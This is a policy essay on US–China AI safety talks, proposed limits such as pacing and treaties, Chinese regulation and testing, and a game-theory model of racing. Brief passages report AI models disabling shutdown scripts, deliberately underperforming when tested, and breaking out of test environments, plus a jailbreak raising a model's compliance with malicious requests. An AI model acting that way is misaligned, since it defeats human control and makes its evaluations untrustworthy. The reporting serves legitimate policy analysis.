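War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) recommends judging the new official dialogue as a confidence-building measure, since it has no means of enforcement or verification. Sheehan's proposal also lacks these, which may be a weakness. A laboratory may know exactly how to test a model but skip the tests because a competitor is about to release its own model.

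Sheehan replies that safety work takes a sustained desire to solve the problem, so a government that did it as a concession would do it badly. This is convincing for research, where a half-hearted team will find little, but less so for simple rules. A company that waited a month before releasing each model would give everyone else time to repair their software, even if it resented the delay.

Knowing more about each other also might not make the race safer. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models of competition between developers. In one, disclosing more about rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, while in the other this happens only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Sheehan wants the two sides to learn about each other's safeguards rather than their capabilities, but that could confirm American fears if Chinese testing turned out to be poor.

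Former American officials support dialogue with China because the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That argument may win over sceptics in Washington, but Beijing can use the talks in the same way. Delegates who think the other side has come to gather intelligence will say less about where their own safeguards fail.

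The approach may also be too slow. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams have met about once every six months, and at McGuire's rate AI capability more than doubles between meetings. Hass says that progress has been "very jagged" and that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the London statement of April 2026 warned that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would have access to some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines until gradual confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust, which could take much longer than a year.

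Official talks could move faster, because the participants can give orders to their own agencies. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected in November was almost exactly what Singer had proposed in May, but neither government has confirmed that it happened.

Supporters can answer that more ambitious options are not available. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If Chan is right, a slow exchange is better than none, and officials from both countries would already know each other if the two sides later wanted a treaty.

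Sheehan admits that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops, and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. He does not say how they would know that they needed to. One sign would be a developer that used a good test to find a dangerous ability in its model, then released the model anyway because a rival was about to release its own. Better tests would not have prevented that release, but a limit on both companies might have.

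## The view that both sides should agree to limits

Supporters of mutual limits want the United States and China each to accept limits on AI if the other does. Their proposals range from a ban on one use of AI, which would require little sacrifice from either country, to a treaty that would stop both from building superintelligence.

### A ban on AI-made biological weapons

Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the mildest proposal to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, reports that Amodei asked the Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

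The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bars both countries from developing biological weapons, with or without AI. A new agreement would add a duty to stop companies' models from helping anyone else develop them. Leading American developers already test for this danger, so Washington would mainly have to make their practice a legal requirement. China would have a harder job because users can remove the safeguards from its open-weight models, so the developers would have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the models themselves.

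Amodei thinks China might cooperate on this out of self-interest, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his administration would help enforce the convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", according to the Carnegie Endowment.

The Biological Weapons Convention, though, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. In 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked possible efforts to build such weapons with its models. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the company's findings, called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. A government that is already breaking the convention would probably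 break a ban on AI assistance too. The ban would be more effective against terrorists, whom neither government wants to help.

### What Amodei and Altman asked of the Security Council

France convened the session, which Stanciuc describes as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei also asked for common testing standards, better ways to evaluate and verify models, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast, shared incident reporting. He told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that his company had slowed development before and would again.

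The American science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any global regulatory scheme. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported cross-border cooperation and emergency response but warned of countries seeking "digital hegemony", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Both countries have a veto in the UN Security Council, so it cannot bind either of them against its will.

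One objection is that the companies were asking for rules that suit them. Roytburg points out that a few well-funded firms could most easily meet demands for extensive testing and verification, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both sell closed models. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that the bigger risk was a few companies and countries controlling AI. His staff had used an open Chinese model to defend against OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on closed American models blocked such use.

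Delangue has a commercial interest too, since his company distributes open models. The cost of testing is the easier part of the objection to answer, because a rule could apply only to models that cost more than, say, $100 million to train, and their developers could afford the tests. Open-weight models are a more serious problem because a developer that learns of a danger after release can withdraw a closed model but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Strict rules would therefore burden open developers most, and many of the leading ones are Chinese.

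### Tests before release

Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, proposes a more demanding limit in *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), under which no AI system should be able to improve itself without express human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks on its own. Developers would test each frontier model against these red lines before releasing it. The American government's AI testing centre and China's AI Safety and Development Association would jointly define terms such as "help" and "autonomous". Andrade also mentions outside audits of training runs that use more than an agreed amount of compute.

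Andrade argues mainly that there are still few companies to regulate. About 50,000 exporters could find ways around the trade controls of 2019, but perhaps two dozen organisations build frontier models in the two countries, and a government can summon their chief executives. He thinks this will change as Chinese companies sell abroad and open-weight models spread.

Washington would need the power to block a release, which Amodei called for in June, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. It has already used a similar power. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank Center for American Progress, describes what amounts to a secret licensing system and says export controls took two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. The system exempts Chinese open-weight models. Beijing would have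 to stop Chinese companies from publishing any model that failed, which would restrict the open releases its AI strategy relies on.

Testing before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents ran on models that OpenAI was still using internally. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants rules that cover more of what labs do internally. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he would make safety standards mandatory, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, and require companies to publish their progress towards AI that improves itself.

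### Pacing the frontier

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI research done by AI could accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the commentator thezvi stresses that the employees were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

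The letter soon had 1,224 signatures. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of safety. By one count, the signatories made up only about 10 per cent of the workforce at Anthropic, 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind, but they included many of the most senior researchers. Nearly a quarter of the early signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list from 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier*).

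Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter but did not promise to slow down. OpenAI said only that it hoped to contribute to government-led work. One reason to involve the government is that competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product may break antitrust law, a problem one OpenAI signatory mentioned.

Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which says that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) sets out his plan. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Companies would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would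 seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Altman promised to do the same, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

Pacing would affect each country differently depending on how the negotiators define it. A cap on model capabilities would bind American companies first and give Chinese companies time to catch up. A limit on how fast each country advances would preserve the American lead, so Beijing would be unlikely to want to sign it. Amodei made agreement less likely by also urging Washington to tighten chip controls on China. The state-backed Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*.

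The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted Bessent to raise pacing with China at the New York session in September. In its report, Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz argue that the two governments do not have to trust each other and need only understand how bad losing control of AI would be. The Communist Party's core interest is to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. They think Beijing probably worries most about an American company rushing out a dangerous model under pressure from investors. If so, Beijing has a selfish reason to ask what Washington is doing about that risk. They offer little direct evidence of what Chinese leaders fear, apart from Xi's public statements about keeping AI under control.

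They recommended that the two governments:

- set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- define a "genuine security threat" that would justify pacing, a phrase they took from a Chinese state television post;
- start a working group on pacing and set a date for it to meet;
- declare that both countries should publish research on how to control AI;
- have Trump and Xi issue a joint statement on loss of control.

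The published results of the September summit did not mention pacing, and none of the five recommendations would have limited a model. Self-interest is enough reason for the two governments to talk, and it might be enough for them to agree to a ban on helping terrorists. It is less clear that it is enough for pacing, because both governments can fear the same accident and still want the other to do most of the slowing down.

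### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, thinks the employees' letter understates the danger. He says experts disagree about whether advanced AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or more than 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he argues, the authorities would close it immediately. Soares does not think "security measures" or oversight could contain machines that improve themselves, so he believes the only safe course is not to build them.

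MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, roughly a twentieth of the usual estimate for training GPT-4, a model from 2023. People could keep using existing AI. Both governments would have to put their AI chips under monitoring and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer. The United States would give up most of the advantage it expects from its lead, and China would stop trying to catch up.

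The ban on research is the most intrusive part, but the treaty would not last long without it. Researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing power, so a fixed cap on it would allow more capable models every year. The treaty would have to restrict what scientists may study and publish, which is far harder to define than the size of a training run.

People outside MIRI also support a strong agreement. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urges Trump and Xi to end the "reckless competition" with a treaty. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who signed the pacing letter, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Unlike Soares, Carroll asked only for the means to impose one.

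### A conservative case for a deal

Mark Beall, who was the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, calls himself a sceptic of broad cooperation with China. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, written for the Beijing summit in May, he proposes a "competition floor". Above it, the United States would tighten export controls and compete without restraint on chips, models and market share. Below it, the two countries would coordinate on AI as a weapon and on runaway AI, whatever happened elsewhere in their relationship.

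Beall had just met Communist Party advisers and directors of AI laboratories in China. He says they complained about export controls and then asked to discuss managed risk instead of competition. He concludes that American pressure was working, and that the 2024 Geneva talks failed because Washington had no leverage. The conversations also fit McGuire's suspicion that Beijing uses safety talks to seek relief from the controls.

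Beall asked the two presidents for one sentence acknowledging the shared risk and for one official on each side to build the coordination. By September the officials were in place, Bessent for the United States and He Lifeng for China, but the presidents had not made the acknowledgment. Beall's view is close to McGuire's, but Beall thinks the United States already has enough leverage to begin. Neither his floor nor his two requests would limit what either country may build, so his conservative case is more for talks than for any particular limit.

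### The Cold War comparison

Beall told one of his hosts in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The host replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

The timing depends on what counts as coordination, since the first agreements came quickly and the deep cuts very slowly:

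| Signed | Agreement | What it limited | Years after the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground | Under 1 |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and SALT I | Defences against missiles, and the number of missile launchers | 9½ |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, which both sides destroyed | 25 |
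| 1991 | START I | Long-range nuclear forces, to 6,000 counted warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Nearly 29 |

The 1972 US–Soviet arms agreement limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, and their arsenals kept growing. A cap on compute could fail in the same way if developers responded by making training more efficient.

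AI is harder to limit than missiles in several respects. Private contractors could sell missiles only to governments, while AI companies sell the same model to hospitals, banks and armies. Holding back a model could therefore delay new medicines, a kind of civilian harm that limits on missiles did not cause. Satellites could count missile silos, but copies of a model are hard to count because anyone who has the file can make more. Large data centres are easier to find, so many ideas for checking an agreement start from them.

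The pace of AI progress is another problem. Formal negotiations on SALT I lasted from November 1969 to May 1972. At McGuire's rate of progress, AI capability would grow about 180-fold in that time, and a threshold the negotiators chose at the start would be useless by the end.

A missile in its silo was dangerous mainly to the enemy, but a model that escapes control may first harm the country that built it. This difference favours limits on AI, because it gives each government some reason to be careful even if the other cheats.

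The remark about the Soviet Union is weak as history, because economic failure and political upheaval brought the country down, and arms control probably saved it money. But it is useful evidence of how the comparison sounds in Beijing. Americans remember a rivalry that both sides survived, while a Chinese official may think of a Communist state that made agreements with Washington and then collapsed. The United States also accepted the Soviet Union as an equal in SALT I, whereas China would be acknowledging that it was behind if it agreed to freeze AI in 2026.

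### Political will, cheating and other countries

Neither government has accepted a limit on AI development. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress notes that this could mean Washington would reconsider if China cooperated, or simply that it would not move. It also points out that the administration disliked regulation but still restricted new models. Trump's shift in November suggests that his position depends on events, which is a reason to have proposals ready before the next accident.

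The risk of cheating is a harder objection. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter that asked every laboratory to pause for six months. According to Lawfare, none did because none could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic's own idea of a pause is therefore conditional. According to Fudan University, it would require laboratories in several countries to stop at the same time, with a way to verify that they had. This would protect an honest company from being left behind, but nobody would stop until verification worked.

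Supporters can reply that some limits are worth having even if they are sometimes broken. If China secretly broke a ban on helping terrorists make biological weapons, it would put its own population at risk. But a secret training run could give it a real advantage, so an agreement to limit the pace of AI development needs much stronger proof of compliance.

Other countries could also undermine a bargain between the United States and China. Dean Ball of OpenAI, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump White House, thinks an agreement between the two would be enough to begin with, because many others would follow. That is plausible for limits on frontier training, which the two countries dominate, but much less plausible for a ban on biological misuse, since someone in a third country could use an open model already in circulation.

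Poorer countries may see limits on AI as a way to keep them behind. The 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons while barring other members from acquiring them, and India and Pakistan never signed it. At the UN Security Council, Pakistan's representative warned that AI safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

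## What China says it wants and what it does about AI safety

McGuire's proposal for pressure, Sheehan's for exchanges and Amodei's for pacing all depend on guesses about what Beijing wants. Chinese leaders' speeches are the easiest evidence to find, but a government can promise to keep AI under human control and then do nothing. Chinese scholars are more specific but cannot commit the government. The rules China imposes on its own companies are better evidence, because complying with them takes time and money.

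### The official position

Xi Jinping gave the fullest statement of China's official position on 17 July 2026, in a speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He called for open-source technology, respect for different cultures and a global governance system with an important role for the United Nations. On safety, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". In the same paragraph, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase Chinese officials and state media use against American technology restrictions.

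In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech contained Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI. She warns that "controllable" has meant several things in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology, and she is not sure that Chinese leaders worry about the same failures as AI safety researchers abroad.

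Two months later, Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) treats his remarks as a reply to Amodei's demand for curbs on China, so it is unclear whether Guo was also rejecting the proposed slowdown.

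Guo was milder the next day, when a reporter asked about the calls for a slowdown in general. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports him saying that China took AI's risks seriously and wanted to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He did not endorse slowing down. A general slowdown would also contradict China's economic policy, because Beijing has been pushing all industries to adopt AI since early 2026.

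What Beijing wants from Washington in particular is less clear. Xiao complained in September that the Chinese government had not published a clear agenda for the new dialogue, which left the United States to propose many of the topics.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

The day before Xi's speech, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Twelve of the founders are Asian and ten are African. The rest are Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia, according to Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed by the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*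 (2026). The 37 signatories did not include the United States, India or any member of the European Union.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is meant to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The ministry does not mention any power to inspect laboratories or block models. When China proposed the organisation in 2025, the diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, and that any willing government could join (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*).

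In his speech, Xi made more concrete offers, though on behalf of China rather than WAICO. Over five years, China will give developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. That is modest, since even if only the other 36 signatories shared the places, each would get about 28 a year. China will also set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It will let 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese system that warns of dangerous weather, which may help a small country's weather service more than any statement about superintelligence.

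Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found similar organisations were not particularly successful, but thinks this offer is more attractive than most. A government that runs its public services on Chinese models would also have a reason to oppose American efforts to restrict those models. WAICO could eventually write useful safety guidelines, but so far it is better evidence that China wants influence than that it fears AI.

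### What Chinese scholars propose and refuse

Xiao wants to keep cooperation narrow. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (May 2026), she proposes joint discussion of safety testing, better communication about major incidents, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cyberspace. By September she had also suggested that the two governments list categories of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber operations that use AI.

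Xiao rejects a "sweeping cooperation framework" as unrealistic, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* by Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore. She also asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks, which is the kind of concession McGuire expects Beijing to seek.

Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, is more ambitious. Besides his plan to develop the Lima principle into red lines for nuclear systems, Sun wants the two countries to agree on a shared way of grading AI risks, including loss of control and AI helping terrorists. He also wants them to discuss job losses and use AI together to forecast disasters and epidemics. Sun hopes this would lead the two countries to see each other as "co-risk bearers", not just competitors. He does not want a "G2" in which they govern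 AI on everyone else's behalf.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets the most explicit conditions, which Concordia AI summarises as three principles:

- **Reciprocity.** Both sides would exchange incident reports and testing methods. Cai says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.
- **Bounded scope.** The talks would cover high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command. Cai would not let "AI security" become a general excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.
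- **Openness.** Developing countries would have a say, and a few technological powers could not turn global governance into a closed club.

Bessent's plan to roll out American best practices worldwide would fail the reciprocity test. Cai's limit on scope would also make it hard to agree on broad rules for open-weight models.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Concordia AI does not report her attaching any conditions to it. Fu has also joined sessions of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose statements call for firmer limits than Xiao does.

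Some Chinese experts do not share the official preference for the United Nations. Just before Trump's May visit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank, took a position closer to a G2 than Sun would like, arguing that only China and the United States had the resources and influence to lead the world towards an effective framework.

### Rules for Chinese companies

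Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from China's mandatory testing and registration, which generally apply to any chatbot that a company offers to the Chinese public. The technical standard for these tests, issued in 2024, lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. That pass mark may be reasonable for offensive text, but it would be far too low for instructions on making a virus.

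The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, argues that some of what the Chinese state calls AI safety is "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. A model may pass a Chinese safety test partly because it refuses to discuss a political protest. So the registration system proves that China can regulate its developers, but not that China shares foreign researchers' fears.

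The Chinese government can also make companies wait. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while regulators finished the rules, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters reporting. The episode is evidence against the claim by some American executives that China would never hold back a product, although the delay applied to public release and did not stop anyone from training a better model.

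Newer rules are closer to what worries Western safety researchers. In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. They told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, says would be the first in the world.

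The most detailed official account of the dangers is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September by TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. The committee warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and asks whether the technology could advance beyond human foresight and control. It describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and others that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It also calls for research on common principles for dealing with catastrophic risk.

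But the committee calls innovation the "first priority", and the framework consists of recommendations. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* ("China's chilling warning of AI risks") compares the framework's appendix on agents to a personnel manual. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves its high-risk actions, and the operator cancels its credentials when taking it out of service. These precautions are sensible against ordinary failures but would be less reliable against a model that could deceive the person approving its actions.

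### Tests for extreme risks

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has published the best-known Chinese tests for extreme risks. Its first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), measured models against two thresholds for each danger. A "yellow line" was an early warning that called for stronger safeguards, and a "red line" marked a danger serious enough to suspend development or release. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests.

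No model crossed a red line. None reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed it for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. The researchers could not rule out that most models had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

The laboratory updated the tests in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes harder cyberattack scenarios and a test of whether one model can manipulate another. The researchers also studied "mis-evolution", in which an agent becomes less safe as it adds to its own memory and tools, and tested ways to prevent these problems. This version covered five areas, which did not include biological or chemical risks.

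Other Chinese institutions do similar work. Tong, Zhao and colleagues, most of them at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published a set of tests for frontier risks called *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026). None of this research obliges a company to withhold a model that does badly in testing.

Outside tests of Chinese models are less reassuring. In September 2025 the American government's testing centre reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. The centre works for a rival government, but a state-affiliated Chinese think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety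 in China #24*. In August 2026 researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot, had bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their own test environment a month earlier, so neither country's leading developers can rely on test environments to contain their models.

### Company promises and American practice

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments. The Carnegie scholar Singer, quoted by China Media Project, saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in China and the US. Few Chinese companies have published detailed plans for meeting such promises. Twelve developers worldwide had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). These frameworks describe which dangers a company tests for and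 when it would pause. Most of the twelve were American and none was Chinese.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.AI, then called Zhipu, promised to publish a framework by February 2025. In November 2026, some staff from Z.AI and Concordia AI produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

| Point of comparison | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
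| Checks before release | Companies must test and register public chatbots, largely for content | No general federal rule; state laws, a voluntary accord and a secret system that has held back some models |
| Tests for extreme risks | Published mainly by research institutes | Published mainly by the developers |
| Company safety frameworks | None of the twelve published by December 2025 | Most of the twelve |
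| Independent monitors inside companies | Not proposed by the government | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI |

American developers have done more than Chinese ones to test their strongest models for catastrophic misuse, but this testing is mostly voluntary, so a company can weaken its safety framework under commercial pressure. Chinese developers have clearer legal duties, but because many of these concern content, a company can meet them without looking for the worst dangers. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group writes in the DigiChina forum that China still imposes only "modest requirements" on the underlying models and concentrates on how people use them.

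### Shared fear or a way to win chips and influence

On a more hopeful reading, Beijing shares the concern about extreme risks. The rules on agents support this, since they burden Chinese companies and seem unlikely to be an attempt to obtain American chips. TC260's framework supports it too. In it, the committee criticises closed models as hard for outsiders to audit, which suits China, but also admits that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that nobody can repair every copy. If the government were using safety only as a slogan, it would have little reason to point out this weakness in Chinese companies' best-known products.

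Chinese officials also fear AI out of self-interest. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to Outlook India. This is as much a fear of American hackers as of runaway AI, but it still gives Beijing a reason to want safeguards on both sides.

On the more suspicious reading, China uses the language of safety to win chips and influence. This better explains why the framework lists American-style export controls as a safety risk, alongside flawed chips and faulty software. A chip shortage can interrupt a service, but it does not make a model deceive its testers. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University's AI governance centre, calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides'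 sincerity" in AI talks. The columnist Chen Xia, quoted by Asia Times (2026), names access to technology and the easing of export controls among the issues "China truly cares about".

China's behaviour over chips does not fit this reading perfectly. China has kept talking without getting any chips, and Trump said in May that Beijing had not approved purchases of Nvidia's H200s, although Washington had cleared some. The Fudan researchers explain that the sales came with a payment to the American government and testing on American soil, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Beijing therefore seems to want a supply that Washington cannot control, and an AI dialogue is unlikely to produce one.

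Some other evidence fits both readings. Lu notes that Chinese leaders began to take the safety of the underlying models more seriously as those models approached the frontier. They may have become more afraid because the danger now came from China's own models, or realised that a country seeking to lead the world in AI has to sound responsible. The framework's release ten days before Xi's visit to Washington looks like preparation for the summit, but the first two versions also came out in September, in 2024 and 2025.

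Neither reading explains why China gives priority to growth. Concordia AI reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that advanced AI could escape human control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. This suggests that many Chinese experts consider the danger real but manageable, and less urgent than the economy. Similarly, Tse says in Outlook India that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how these are "framed and prioritised".

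On this evidence, Beijing's concern about cyberattacks and uncontrolled agents is probably genuine, even though it also uses safety to argue against export controls. There is much less evidence that it fears superintelligence enough to slow down. Beijing is therefore more likely to accept Bessent's incident channel and Xiao's narrow projects than Amodei's pacing. It would show more clearly how far its concern goes if it stopped a leading Chinese company from publishing an open-weight model that had failed a test for biological misuse. The government showed in 2023 that it could hold products back, but blocking such a release would reduce the influence abroad that China hopes to gain from open models.

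## Does one side's restraint hand the lead to the other?

In September 2026 Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development because "the Chinese won't pause". He may be right, since Beijing gives priority to growth. But he also assumed that American developers would lose their lead if they slowed down. Whether they would depends on how far ahead they are and how Chinese developers keep up. The fear of losing the lead is easiest to understand through a game with invented numbers.

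### A game for two governments

Suppose AI carries no danger and each government can race or hold back. If one races while the other holds back, the one that races gets the best result, worth 4, and the other gets 1. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend heavily and neither pulls ahead.

| Your choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
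| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Suppose each country gets 4 if it races while the other holds back, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 1 if it holds back while the other races. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither country can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless something else, such as a penalty for racing, changes the payoffs.

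Now add the danger. Suppose that any racing, by one country or both, causes a disaster with probability q, and that a disaster is worth 0 to both. Every payoff except the 3 for mutual restraint shrinks to (1 − q) of its old value. Racing alone is now worth 4(1 − q), which is less than 3 once q is above 0.25. At q = 0.4 the table looks like this:

| Your choice | The other holds back | The other races |
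|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0.6 |
| Race | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The best choice now depends on what the other country does. This is an assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it were sure enough that the other would too. If the other holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p + 0.6(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 2.4p + 1.2(1 − p), so holding back is the better choice when p is above 0.5. A government needs less assurance if it thinks racing is more dangerous. For other levels of danger q above 0.25, p must exceed (1 − q)/(3q), which is 78 per cent at q = 0.3 and 22 per cent at q = 0.6.

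If the other country is certain to race, though, racing is still the better choice whenever q is below 1. A government that believes AI may well cause a catastrophe can still race because it is sure its rival will. Bessent's remark follows this reasoning, whatever he thinks of the danger.

That result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that the probability of disaster is 0.3 if one country races and 0.7 if both do. If the other country races, joining is worth 0.6 and staying out is worth 0.7. If the other country holds back, racing is worth 2.8 and holding back is worth 3. Each country therefore does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

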